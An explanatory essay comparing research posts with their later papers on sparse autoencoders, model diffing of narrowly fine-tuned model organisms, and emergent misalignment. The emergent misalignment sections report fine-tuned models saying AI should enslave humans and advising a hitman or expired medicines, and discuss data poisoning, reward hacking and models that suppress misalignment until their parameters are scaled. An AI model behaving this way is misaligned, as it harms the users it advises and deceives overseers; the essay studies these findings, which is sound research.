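The meta-SAE result gained less. The main addition was a quiz in which GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, read descriptions of the meta-latents that made up one latent and had to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, so the decompositions are clearly related to the latents. But the four wrong options were random, and a single clue such as "German" would often eliminate them. The quiz can't show that the meta-latents are more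 basic than the latents they describe.

Leask and colleagues also reported that the meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions, so its decompositions miss almost half of it. The paper omits the post's discussion of what the missing part might contain.

Bussmann and colleagues became more confident about one result without much new evidence. Meta-latents resemble the latents of a small autoencoder trained in the ordinary way. In both the post and the conference paper, the team showed that replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ordinary ones made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. In the post, they said they did not have a good grasp of whether the two kinds of latent were substantially different. They had linked latents that shared a meta-latent and, separately, latents that resembled the same ordinary latent, and only about 29 per cent of the links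 agreed. They left this comparison out of the conference paper and concluded that larger autoencoders' latents "are indeed composed of latents from smaller SAEs".

The limitations changed in a similar way. In August the team wrote that they had worked on only one meta-SAE, trained on one autoencoder at one point in one small model. (They had trained another, on eight autoencoders at once, for a side experiment.) In the paper, they write that they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. This is accurate for the paper as a whole, but they never tried a meta-SAE on Gemma in it, so a reader could easily think that both halves of the argument had been tested on two models.

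They don't say why they cut the city experiment. It was small and its results were patchy, so it probably wouldn't have impressed reviewers. But the question was whether latents are the basic units of the model's computation, and without the experiment, the case against atomicity depends on how well directions can be reconstructed and labelled. Only the post has evidence on whether meta-latents do anything inside the model.

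### The submission and the final text

The anonymous submission already had the broad title, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and its abstract differed from the final one by only one sentence, so the title was not a response to peer review. The authors were preparing the modest workshop paper at about the same time, so within a few months they presented the stitching experiment both as a study of how autoencoders scale and as half of a case against them.

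The missing sentence was about BatchTopK, a method for training autoencoders. The existing TopK method keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, such as four, for every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of four across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use six and a simple one two. The team had used it for the meta-SAE in August. In the submission, they listed it as their third contribution and called it the state of the art for training autoencoders at a fixed average sparsity.

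In the final paper, they cite BatchTopK as separate work and no longer make the claim. Unlike Turner's team with activation addition, they had not changed their minds about the method. According to ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published it as a separate workshop paper at NeurIPS 2024. The conference paper has a clearer theme without it, as Nanda and Carlini would recommend, but a reader who compared only the two versions might mistake the missing claim for a retraction.

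The appendix was revised more lightly. The arXiv text still has "Redacted URL" where links should be, and it cites a benchmark as "Anonymous". A footnote says the citation will be replaced in the final version, which the authors had meant to do once the benchmark's developers had published it.

### How later work has treated the claim

In the appendix, Leask and colleagues had used tests from that benchmark to see which size of autoencoder worked best in practice. In one, they tried to predict properties such as a review's sentiment from a single latent, and the best size depended on the dataset. In another, Targeted Probe Perturbation, they deleted the latents for one concept and checked whether the model's other concepts were affected. Larger autoencoders tended to do worse, though not consistently.

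The second test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, has not held up well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating autoencoders, and concluded that nobody should use this test at its usual settings. This slightly weakens the conference paper's advice to choose an autoencoder size for each task, but doesn't affect its stitching or meta-SAE results.

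Theoretical work has mostly supported the negative claim. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICLR 2026 paper, analyzes mathematically when autoencoders can recover a model's true features. It concludes that they generally can't recover them fully unless the features are extremely sparse, meaning that very few are active at once. This claim is more precise than the one in the 2025 title because it gives a condition under which autoencoders could succeed. But the analysis assumes that true features exist, which Leask and colleagues left open.

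Researchers have also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and found that the autoencoders could reconstruct the data well without recovering those features. On real language models, three simple baselines did about as well as fully trained autoencoders on common measures of quality. Leask and colleagues ran no such baseline for their quiz, so it isn't clear how much of the 73 per cent depends on the meta-SAE having learned anything.

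Others accept that latents can be mixtures and treat this as a practical problem, since someone who steers a model with a latent for one idea doesn't want to change others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with autoencoders on practical tasks in a 2025 post. Leask and Nanda followed their paper's suggestion to look for different approaches, and later that year they and their co-author Noura Al Moubayed published an alternative way of decomposing activations at ICML.

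## Traces of narrow fine-tuning: a preliminary update becomes a 2026 conference paper

Model diffing compares a model's activations before and after its latest round of training. In 2025 a MATS team tried this on models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as baking or risky investments. The team ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on random web pages unrelated to the subject. The difference between the two sets of activations still revealed the subject.

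Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) announced the finding on 5 September 2025 in a forum post, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The preprint appeared on arXiv in October under the same title, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2026. ICLR's submission deadline was 24 September, so the team finished the submitted version less than three weeks after posting. The post has four authors, including Neel Nanda, and the paper has seven. Cameron Holmes, one of the added authors, had given feedback on the post.

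### Model organisms

Biologists study model organisms, such as fruit flies and mice, to learn about other species. Alignment researchers use the term for a language model deliberately trained to have a known odd property. They want to study problems that might arise by accident in widely used models, such as a hidden goal, but they can't easily find a natural example or be sure that they have understood one. With a model organism, they know the right answer in advance. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, have tested automated auditors on models into which they had inserted alignment problems.

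Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning an existing model on a narrow set of examples. Minder's team studied 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the 20 false-fact organisms themselves and took the rest from earlier projects.

| Family | Training material | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented documents that treat a false claim as true | 20 |
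| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice on one subject, which makes the model behave badly on others too | 6 |
| Taboo | A guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word but must not reveal it | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | Lists of numbers that pass on a love of cats | 1 |

One set of false documents gave bad tips for baking cakes, including an oven temperature of 450 degrees. Another reported that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they had rejected.

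The finding matters because researchers use such models to test their tools. If narrow training leaves a trace that simple subtraction can find, a new method that detects the false belief about Kansas may have passed an easy test, and it could still fail on a model that picked up a false belief from ordinary, varied data. Researchers who study how a model organism works inside have a similar problem, since they may be describing a side effect of its training.

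### Reading the difference

Minder and his co-authors call their method the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL:

1. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
2. They subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the texts. This gives one difference, δ, for each of the five positions.
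3. They translate each δ into words with an existing technique called Patchscope.
4. They steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts.

For Patchscope, the team gave the model a short prompt that repeats each word after an arrow and ends in a question mark. They replaced the activations at the question mark with δ and looked at the most likely next tokens. Words from the prompt sometimes appeared among these tokens, so the team used three prompts and kept only the tokens that all three produced.

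The result is surprising because step 2 averages over 10,000 web pages. This should remove most of what is particular to any one page, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes on any text. The most likely token was "Culinary" for the cake model and "stocks" for a model trained on risky financial advice. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model began with "a cozy cat coffee", although its training data contained only numbers.

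To measure this, Minder and colleagues had another language model judge how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject. In the paper, 20 to 80 per cent were relevant at the best of the five positions, depending on the model and the family. Either model's activations alone produced far fewer relevant tokens. Steered answers also resembled the training data much more closely than unsteered ones.

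### How the post described itself

The post was less tentative than a preliminary update usually is. It opened with a "Claim" that activation differences on unrelated text "reliably reveal" the subject of the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues labelled only their investigation of why this happens as preliminary. They also said they were still revising their methods, evaluation and code in public, and mentioned an "upcoming paper" in a reply to a reader.

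They later added an undated note at the top of the post recommending the paper for a fuller understanding. The note doesn't mention that any results changed. An appendix still asks readers to cite the post, whose main figures differ a good deal from the paper's.

### The automated investigator

To test whether the relevant tokens could be used to work out what the model had learned, the team did not rely on their own judgement but used an interpretability agent, a language model that investigates another model. They gave it the tokens for the first five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could also put a limited number of further prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It received no hints about the subject.

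The baseline agent had the unsteered answers and could question both models, but it had no information derived from activations. The strongest baseline could send 50 prompts, while the ADL agent could send at most five. Another model graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had roughly the right subject, and the team treated 4 or more as a strong understanding of the training.

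| Agent | Grade 2 or more, post | Grade 2 or more, paper | Grade 4 or more, post | Grade 4 or more, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, 5 prompts | 97% | 91% | 60% | 30% |
| ADL, no prompts | 94% | 82% | 39% | 24% |
| Baseline, 50 prompts | 12% | 39% | 6% | 1% |

The ADL agent still clearly outperforms the baseline, but its lead on the broad subject shrank from about eight times the baseline's success rate to a little over twice. Its own rate hardly fell, so most of the change came from a better baseline. The team built both agents on GPT-5-chat in September, then switched to GPT-5 with reasoning turned on for the paper, and an appendix shows that the gap is wider with a weaker model. A reader of the post would therefore have overestimated how much the activations add to what a good investigator can learn by asking questions.

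When identifying specific details, the ADL agent reached a grade of 4 on half as many organisms as in the post, but the baseline's rate fell even further, so the ratio between them rose from 10 to 30. In the abstract, Minder and colleagues write that their agent is "over 30 times better at identifying specific details", but leave out its 30 per cent success rate. The ratio is also fragile because the baseline's rate is only 1 per cent. One organism out of 33 would be 3 per cent, so that figure can't be a share of organisms. It may be a share of individual runs, since the team ran every agent five times, in which case it represents one or two successes out of 165.

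The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team also changed the method between versions. In the post, they kept a Patchscope token only if it was among the 100 most likely for all three patterns. In the paper, they raised that limit to 16,384 and averaged grades over the five runs. If the post's grades came from single runs, which the team didn't specify, some of the high ones may have been due to chance.

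The paper adds a statistical analysis that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Access to the activation results and a larger number of prompts each raised the grades. Using GPT-5 rather than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent made no clear difference. The baselines did very well on the six Taboo models, whose responses openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game, so those models are a poor test of the value of reading activations.

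Because the results depend on language models as graders, the team also compared three of them. GPT-5 mini, the grader for the main results, judged more tokens relevant than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Agreement among the three was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The range of 20 to 80 per cent is thus somewhat generous, but all three graders found many more relevant tokens in the difference than in either model's own activations.

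This check can't have been in the submitted version, because Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, after ICLR's deadline. The team could have added it in response to reviewers or on their own initiative. The acknowledgements list ten people and don't mention anonymous reviewers.

### Testing the explanation

Minder and his co-authors suspect overfitting, in which a model learns features of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words more probable in every context. This helps during fine-tuning but slightly worsens its predictions on all other text.

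The post's evidence for this was indirect. For two false facts in one small model, training on fewer documents left a weaker trace but also taught the model the false fact less well, so the trace might only have reflected how much the model had learned. The paper moves this experiment to an appendix and adds a more direct test.

The team ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side. At each token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the same part of the original model's activations, and left the rest unchanged. If h is a list of activations and P keeps only the part along δ, the fine-tuned model continues from P(h_original) + (h_tuned − P(h_tuned)). For example, suppose there were only two activations and δ pointed along the first. If the fine-tuned model had (5, 3) and the original had (1, 2), the fine-tuned model would continue from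 (1, 3).

Overfitting predicts that this should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text:

| Model | Training documents | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Worse | Better |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Worse | Better |
| Gemma 3 1B | Worse | Worse, but by less |

Replacing the activations along 50 random directions had almost no effect, so the intervention alone does not explain why the model did worse on the training documents. On ordinary text, removing the bias improved performance in two of the three models, but not in Gemma. The team guessed that fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that it came to rely on the bias directions for everything. That could be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result. In the introduction, they write that removing the bias improves performance on unrelated data, without mentioning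 the exception.

All three were false-fact models, which the overfitting explanation fits most naturally. It is harder to apply to the cat model, whose training documents were lists of numbers with no visible common subject. The causal test did not include that model, so overfitting is well supported for one family of models and a reasonable guess for the others.

The descriptions of these experiments also contain small mistakes. Both the post and the paper list Llama 3.2 8B, a model Meta never released, and elsewhere give its size as 1B. The paper's main text and captions are also inconsistent about whether some averages cover three false facts or five.

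### Mixing in ordinary text

If the trace arises because the training documents all share a subject, adding documents on other subjects should weaken it. The team tested this in both versions, at very different scales.

| | Post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | One false fact (Kansas) | Three false facts in each of three models |
| Fine-tuning documents | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Ordinary text that was enough to weaken the trace | An equal amount | A tenth as much |
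| Agents' grades with equal amounts | All scored 1 | None averaged 2 or more |
| What remained | Nothing that the agents could use | Some relevant tokens in Qwen |

The post concluded from a single case that adding roughly as much other text as there was fine-tuning data appears sufficient to remove the bias. Its opening summary called the added text chat data, but the experiment used the kind of web-style text that models are trained on before fine-tuning.

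The larger experiment mostly supported the idea, but relevant tokens never completely disappeared from Qwen, even with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning documents. Llama's trace vanished with only a tenth as much, but Llama also learned the false fact less well. This drop in learning was smaller in the other two models. The team measured learning by averaging three tests of belief: a multiple-choice question, an open question, and a comparison in which the model chose the more likely of two accounts of the world.

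A model organism that loses its false fact no longer serves its purpose, so mixing is a trade-off between removing the bias and keeping the fact, and the balance depends on the model. So in the abstract of the third arXiv version, which has the ICLR 2026 text, the authors write that mixing is enough to "mostly remove" the bias, and that they "cannot be sure that there are no further issues".

### What such models can stand in for

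Minder and colleagues' warning about model organisms became firmer between the post and the paper. In September, they wrote that these organisms "may not be realistic case studies" for real-world training. In the paper's abstract, they still say only that the organisms might not be a realistic proxy for broader training such as chat-tuning. But in the conclusion, they call the problem a "fundamental limitation" of the organisms as case studies of ordinary training. Their main concern is research on models' internal workings, and they don't claim that behaviour seen in a model organism is fake.

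Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in both versions. The team usually compared a chat model before and after narrow fine-tuning. In this experiment, they instead subtracted the activations of the base model, the text predictor that existed before chat training, so the difference contained everything the model had learned from chat training as well as the false fact. In tests of five facts in two small models, the agent identified the false fact about as well as it did with the usual comparison.

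The paper concludes that narrow fine-tuning signals "completely overpower" any traces of chat training, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support. The trace was weaker than in the usual comparison, and the agent's task was to find the narrow subject, so its success doesn't show that the effects of chat training had become unreadable. The post said only that the bias "remains detectable" and that the agent's performance was comparable, which is closer to the result.

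The paper also examines more realistic specialisation, in image-and-text models that other developers had adapted to a professional domain. The traces were weaker there but still partly detectable. This supports the warning, because it suggests that very clear traces are typical of model organisms and a poor guide to models that companies have specialised for real work.

The post's conclusion suggested that models are "always thinking about their recent finetuning", even on unrelated prompts, which went further than any of the experiments. The paper's conclusion drops this suggestion and describes traces and biases, which the team had measured. The post also left open whether emergent misalignment and subliminal learning partly depend on the bias. The paper's main text doesn't settle this, although an appendix reports tests of mixed training data on the emergent misalignment organisms.

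### What a reader's questions led to

A commenter on the post asked whether the difference was a constant shift or depended on what the model was reading, and suggested looking further into long texts. One author replied that averaging over so many texts makes the difference mostly independent of context. He attached a comparison of the first 256 positions for the cake model, in which only the first token stood out, and said he would probably put the analysis in an appendix of the paper. The paper examines positions up to 128 in its main text. Later positions generally carry less information, but an agent given only one of them can often still identify the subject, so the trace extends beyond the first few tokens that the post examined.

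The commenter also wondered whether the effect came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Most of the organisms had been made this way. The author answered that fully fine-tuned models behaved the same, and the paper has an appendix on the question. The commenter also asked whether the trace would grow steadily as one moves the original model's parameters towards the fine-tuned model's, and thought this would fit the mixing result. The author found the idea interesting but disagreed that it fit that result. He expected blended parameters to behave like a model trained for fewer steps, whereas mixing in unrelated data from the start means that a strong bias no longer helps.

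He reports in his reply that when the team added the cake difference to the original model, which had never seen the false documents, the model began writing scientific-sounding texts about cake, but without the false facts. The difference seems to carry the subject and style of the training data more than its particular claims. That would help to explain why an agent names the subject for 91 per cent of organisms but gets most of the details right for 30 per cent.

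The abstract on ICLR's page for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* differs from the one in the third arXiv version. It omits the ratios of two and 30, the word "overfitting" and the qualifier "mostly", saying that mixing in ordinary text "is enough to remove this bias". The page doesn't date this wording, which may come from the submission form and so be older than the arXiv text. Someone who read only the conference page before building a cleaner model organism would expect the traces to disappear, but in Qwen they didn't.

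## Emergent misalignment: from preprint and post to a journal article

Six of the model organisms that Minder's team studied showed emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had discovered the effect and announced it on 25 February 2025. In the earlier cases the post came before the paper, but the post *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reprinted the abstract and introduction of a finished paper.

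A team member later recalled in a forum thread that they had sent an earlier version to ICML, put the paper on arXiv and thought they were done. Then an editor at *Nature* asked whether they wanted to submit it there.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Before the post | The team sends an earlier version to ICML |
| February 2025 | arXiv preprint, and a post with its abstract and introduction |
| 18 April 2025 | Nature receives the manuscript |
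| 2025 | Workshop paper at ICLR and conference paper at ICML, both with the preprint's title |
| 19 November 2025 | Nature accepts the article |
| 14 January 2026 | Nature publishes it online, under a new title |

Nature also published the referees' reports and the authors' replies, so readers can see which changes the referees asked for and which the authors made on their own.

### Training a model to write insecure code

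The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary request with a reply that contained only code with an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the user wanted a function that copies a file, and the code gave everyone on the computer full access to the copy.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, suggested that a bored user try the expired medicines in the cabinet, or advised someone tired of her husband to hire a hitman. On average, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

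GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. The team threw out answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for agreement with human values.

Three control models helped to narrow down the cause:

| Model | Training examples | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
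| Insecure | Insecure code, with no explanation | 20% |
| Secure | The same requests, with secure code | None |
| Educational | The same insecure code, which the user requests for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | None |
| Jailbroken | An assistant that agrees to harmful requests | None or almost none |

The educational model is the most informative control because it was trained on the same replies as the insecure model, and only the requests differed. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't produce the effect. The authors suggested that the apparent intention behind the code also matters.

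The researchers also trained a model that became misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and another on lists of numbers written by an AI told to be "evil and misaligned". The lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The second model also gave misaligned answers, though this depended more on how the questions were formatted.

### The post and the article side by side

The post reproduces the preprint's opening, so the two agree on everything below.

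| | Post and preprint, February 2025 | Nature article, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs* | *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* |
| Main rate | 20% | "as many as 50%" |
| Model with that rate | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| Models named in the abstract | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | The same two |
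| Experiments not in the post | | GPT-4.1, a base model, the course of training, controls for the number lists |
| Explanation | The intention behind the code seems to matter, but the full explanation is open | Harmful behaviours may share features inside the model |
| Risk | The effect is important to understand | Accidents in deployed models, and deliberate data poisoning |

The ICML paper kept the preprint's title but had a new abstract. Betley and colleagues opened it with GPT-4o alone, whereas the post's abstract began with "a model" and reported the effect in a range of models. They also gave more prominence to their automated evaluations.

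### Where the 50 per cent comes from

The Nature abstract of *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-4o and the Qwen model and, in the same sentence, reports misaligned responses in up to half of cases. This is easy to misread, because neither model reached that rate on the original questions. The introduction gives the rate as roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that the abstract doesn't mention. In the article's plots of Qwen during training, the rate stays below 8 per cent.

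The 50 per cent figure also comes from fewer training runs: three, compared with ten for the post's GPT-4o figure. GPT-4.1 is not among the five models the article focuses on.

The team chose the eight questions themselves, and also wrote and preregistered 48 others to check that the effect wasn't limited to those eight. One of Nature's referees noted that misalignment dropped a lot on the preregistered questions, to around 3 per cent or less for every model except GPT-4o. A forum reader of the preprint gave GPT-4o's rate on them as 5.7 per cent, against 5.2 per cent for the jailbroken model. If that is right, the contrast between GPT-4o and the jailbroken model depends heavily on the eight questions and on separate benchmarks of deception and ethics.

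When the team asked for answers as Python code, every insecure model gave more misaligned answers, including some models that had given none before.

The authors told the referees that they didn't think the exact rate was very important, because it varies with the model and the prompt, and that their main contribution was showing that the effect exists. This is a reasonable defence, because in Nanda's terms the claim is an existence proof, and going from zero to 20 per cent on any fair set of questions is enough for one. But it makes the highest rate an odd choice to report in the abstract.

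### What the referees asked for

The first referee found the result very surprising and wanted the authors to set out their hypotheses earlier. After one revision this referee recommended acceptance. The second, who thought the work "original, but of questionable significance", made a long list of requests. The *Peer Review File* shows how the authors dealt with them:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
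| Show the effect in other subjects | Cited studies by other groups, which the editor agreed was enough |
| Add controls for the number lists | Added two, and neither model became misaligned |
| Test at lower temperatures, where a model's word choices are less random | Added, and the effect persisted with no clear pattern |
| Test harmless code that contains words like "exploit" and "kill" | Declined, because neither word appears in the training data |
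| Compare the AI judge with human judges | Ran no new test, but cited their earlier manual checks |
| Evaluate defences | Summarised other groups' work |
| Drop the term "emergent misalignment" | Declined |

The largest additions since the post are the experiments on a base model and on the course of training. The referees' first reports discuss these experiments, so they were already in the manuscript that Nature received. During journal review, the authors added controls and discussion, and they say they rewrote every section for a wider readership.

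The authors introduce the number lists as their "first new result", which is misleading for anyone who has read the February post, because that experiment is already in it. They had also told the second referee that they would prioritize moving the experiment to an appendix if Nature accepted the paper, but it is the first experiment in the article's main text.

In the second round, the referee raised the refusal paper by Arditi and colleagues, arguing that if a single direction controls refusal, it is no surprise that a narrow dataset can make a model unlearn refusal everywhere. Betley's team replied that a jailbroken model complies with harmful requests, while their model gives harmful answers to innocent ones. Results from the jailbroken control support this distinction, although it looks less sharp on the preregistered questions.

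The second referee still had "substantial reservations" in their last published report, and the review file ends with the authors' reply to it. Nature's acceptance therefore shows that the editor and one referee were satisfied, but the second referee may not have been.

The file also contains a paragraph that the authors drafted for the article but cut because they thought it would add more speculation than clarity. The paragraph, which they pasted into their reply, compares their result with unlearning, where attempts to remove particular information from a model can have wider effects.

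### The word "emergent"

The second referee called the term "emergent misalignment" hype, because scientists who study complex systems use "emergence" in a different sense, and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. The authors first replied that other papers had already adopted their term. When the referee rejected that argument, the authors offered a definition from research on language models, in which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't.

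The post had no such definition. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the authors defend theirs with evidence that the effect grows with a model's size and ability. It was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. But the article also cites a study that found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and found no increase with size in the Gemma family. The authors concede that they can't show that weak models are incapable of it. Their evidence fits the looser claim that larger models usually show more of it.

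The new title drops the phrase "emergent misalignment", but the text uses it throughout. Neither reply explains the change, which could equally be due to the referee or to Nature's general readership.

### Explanation and risk

One popular theory was that the effect depends on chat training. The team tested this by fine-tuning the base version of the Qwen model, which had no chat training, on insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they put each question inside a small web application for it to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and the team concluded that the theory was wrong.

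The referee objected that this test looked too much like the training data. Some answers do count as both insecure code and misalignment, and the authors warn in a caption that the rates should be interpreted with caution. They raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 to filter out such answers. Their conclusion is better supported because researchers at OpenAI also found the effect in models without safety training, using ordinary text.

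The experiments on the course of training tested whether developers could stop training after a model has learned its task but before it becomes misaligned. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40 and in their misalignment only after it. But coding performance was still improving at that point, so stopping then would leave the model less skilled. The article describes coding performance and misalignment as "closely intertwined" in its introduction and "not tightly coupled" in its results, though the practical advice is the same either way.

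The article relies on other groups' work to explain the underlying cause. OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. This explanation goes well beyond the post, but the article still lists the cause as an open question.

The article discusses risk much more than the post does. Companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and the authors write that this could produce broad misalignment in a deployed model, either by accident or because an attacker has tampered with the data. They add that their tests may not predict real harm. In their second reply to the referees, they went further and agreed that the effect is unlikely in most realistic cases, where developers choose their data carefully, but that sentence isn't in the article. In the closing summary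 of its announcement, Nature Asia (2026) leaves out both caveats and says the authors concluded that mitigation strategies are needed.

The authors' most realistic example was reward hacking on real coding tasks, again from OpenAI. They cited it to the referee as a form of emergent misalignment, though earlier in the same reply they wrote that reward hacking did not cause broad misalignment. The case is stronger now because, according to the literature review in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers have since found emergent misalignment after reward hacking in the reinforcement learning used to train production models.

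The same review casts doubt on the article's suggestion that mixing harmless examples into the training data is a viable way to reduce the effect. Betley's team based this suggestion on a finding by OpenAI's researchers, who had needed at least 75 per cent insecure code to produce the effect. A 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on such mixtures can appear aligned on general tests but remain misaligned on prompts that resemble the training data.

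### Reading only the digest

Someone who reads only the February post will correctly understand the design, the control models and the 20 per cent figure. The authors also say near the top that they don't fully understand the effect, and that every fine-tuned model was inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. The post presents the main rate more clearly than the Nature abstract because it gives the figure next to the model it belongs to.

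Someone who reads only the post will miss what the paper puts after its introduction. The post says that the evaluation questions were selected, but not that the rate of misaligned answers was lower on the preregistered ones. It doesn't explain how the judge worked, has no limitations section, and leaves out the base model and the later work on causes.

Another forum post, *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, describes how lucky the discovery was, which none of the formal versions seem to do. One of the questions that revealed the effect produces misaligned answers only about 5 per cent of the time in its final wording, and the post's writer, a member of the team, certainly hadn't sampled it a hundred times. A colleague had to suggest checking whether the model was really misaligned. This matters when judging the eight questions, since the project began with a question that happened to work.

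### A reply that began as a post

The original team had left open why a model would learn to be harmful in general when its training data contained only one kind of harm. Edward Turner and Anna Soligo addressed this question in a July 2025 post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They called the post a research update, so this project followed the more usual path from forum to conference. (Edward Turner is not Alex Turner, who worked on activation addition.)

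They first tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice produced a model that answered about 60 per cent of medical questions badly, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. They then added good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, fewer than 5 per cent of the model's medical answers were bad.

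What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The training minimised

loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

KL divergence measures how much two models' next-word probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the model in training with the original chat model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a high enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

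So a model can learn the narrow behaviour. To find out why it normally doesn't, the authors compared narrow and general versions of three kinds of fine-tuning: a single steering vector, and a small and a larger LoRA add-on. They made three comparisons:

1. **Efficiency.** They scaled each version's learned parameters up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples. The general version reached a lower loss, and usually did so with smaller parameters.
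2. **Stability.** They replaced the learned parameters x with √(1−ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for instance, the result is 0.8 of the original plus 0.6 of the noise. The narrow version got worse faster at every noise level.
3. **Reversion.** They took a narrow model, removed the penalty and went on training. It became generally misaligned.

The third result is the most direct. Without the penalty, further training moves the model out of the narrow solution. According to a footnote, the reverse also happens, and adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually makes its misalignment narrow.

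The first result puzzled one reader, to whom it seemed natural that general misalignment would be simpler to learn, but not that it would also do better on medical questions. A co-author replied that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and that the training loss penalises rare misses heavily. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, so its average loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.51. A narrow model that gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten, but 0.001 on the tenth, has an average loss of 0.79, even though it does better on most questions.

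The reader wasn't convinced, since language models are very good at telling when a question is medical. The co-author had offered the explanation as a possibility and said the experiments to test it were still under way. Another reader found the whole result unsurprising because GPT-4o had written the bad advice from a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and learning to follow that instruction everywhere may be easier than learning when to follow it.

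According to a second footnote, some models trained with a weaker penalty scored zero on the general questions, but scaling up their learned parameters made them misaligned. They had learned the general behaviour and were suppressing it, which matters to anyone who wants to build a narrow model organism.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* appeared at ICLR 2026 with the halves of the post's title swapped. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) were already using the new order in seminar slides dated 12 November. The swap does not change the claim, and the measurements the paper's abstract puts first, stability and efficiency, are the ones in the post.

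The conference paper's abstract adds a reference to a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, and introduces datasets that cause the effect more consistently. These may be the medical, financial and extreme sports datasets that Edward Turner's group put on arXiv in June 2025, in which case the paper combines two earlier projects. The abstract also presents emergent misalignment as a case study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a model to learn one rule when several fit its data. The post offered "some mechanistic explanation" of a single effect, from experiments on bad medical advice alone.

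## Influential posts that never became papers

*Causal Scrubbing*, a December 2022 forum post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test explanations of neural networks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in another post that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple linear probes at a practical task, and that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

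Neither post seems to have an arXiv or conference version. The eight researchers asked readers to cite their post as an Alignment Forum publication, though they also described the method in a PDF formatted like a paper, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues). The DeepMind team wrote that its results weren't "a good fit for turning into a paper".

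### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Researchers often check an explanation of a network with ablations, as Nanda did in his grokking work. The 2022 post criticized the way each team chose its own checks and then relied on its own judgement. It aimed for one procedure that would work for almost any explanation.

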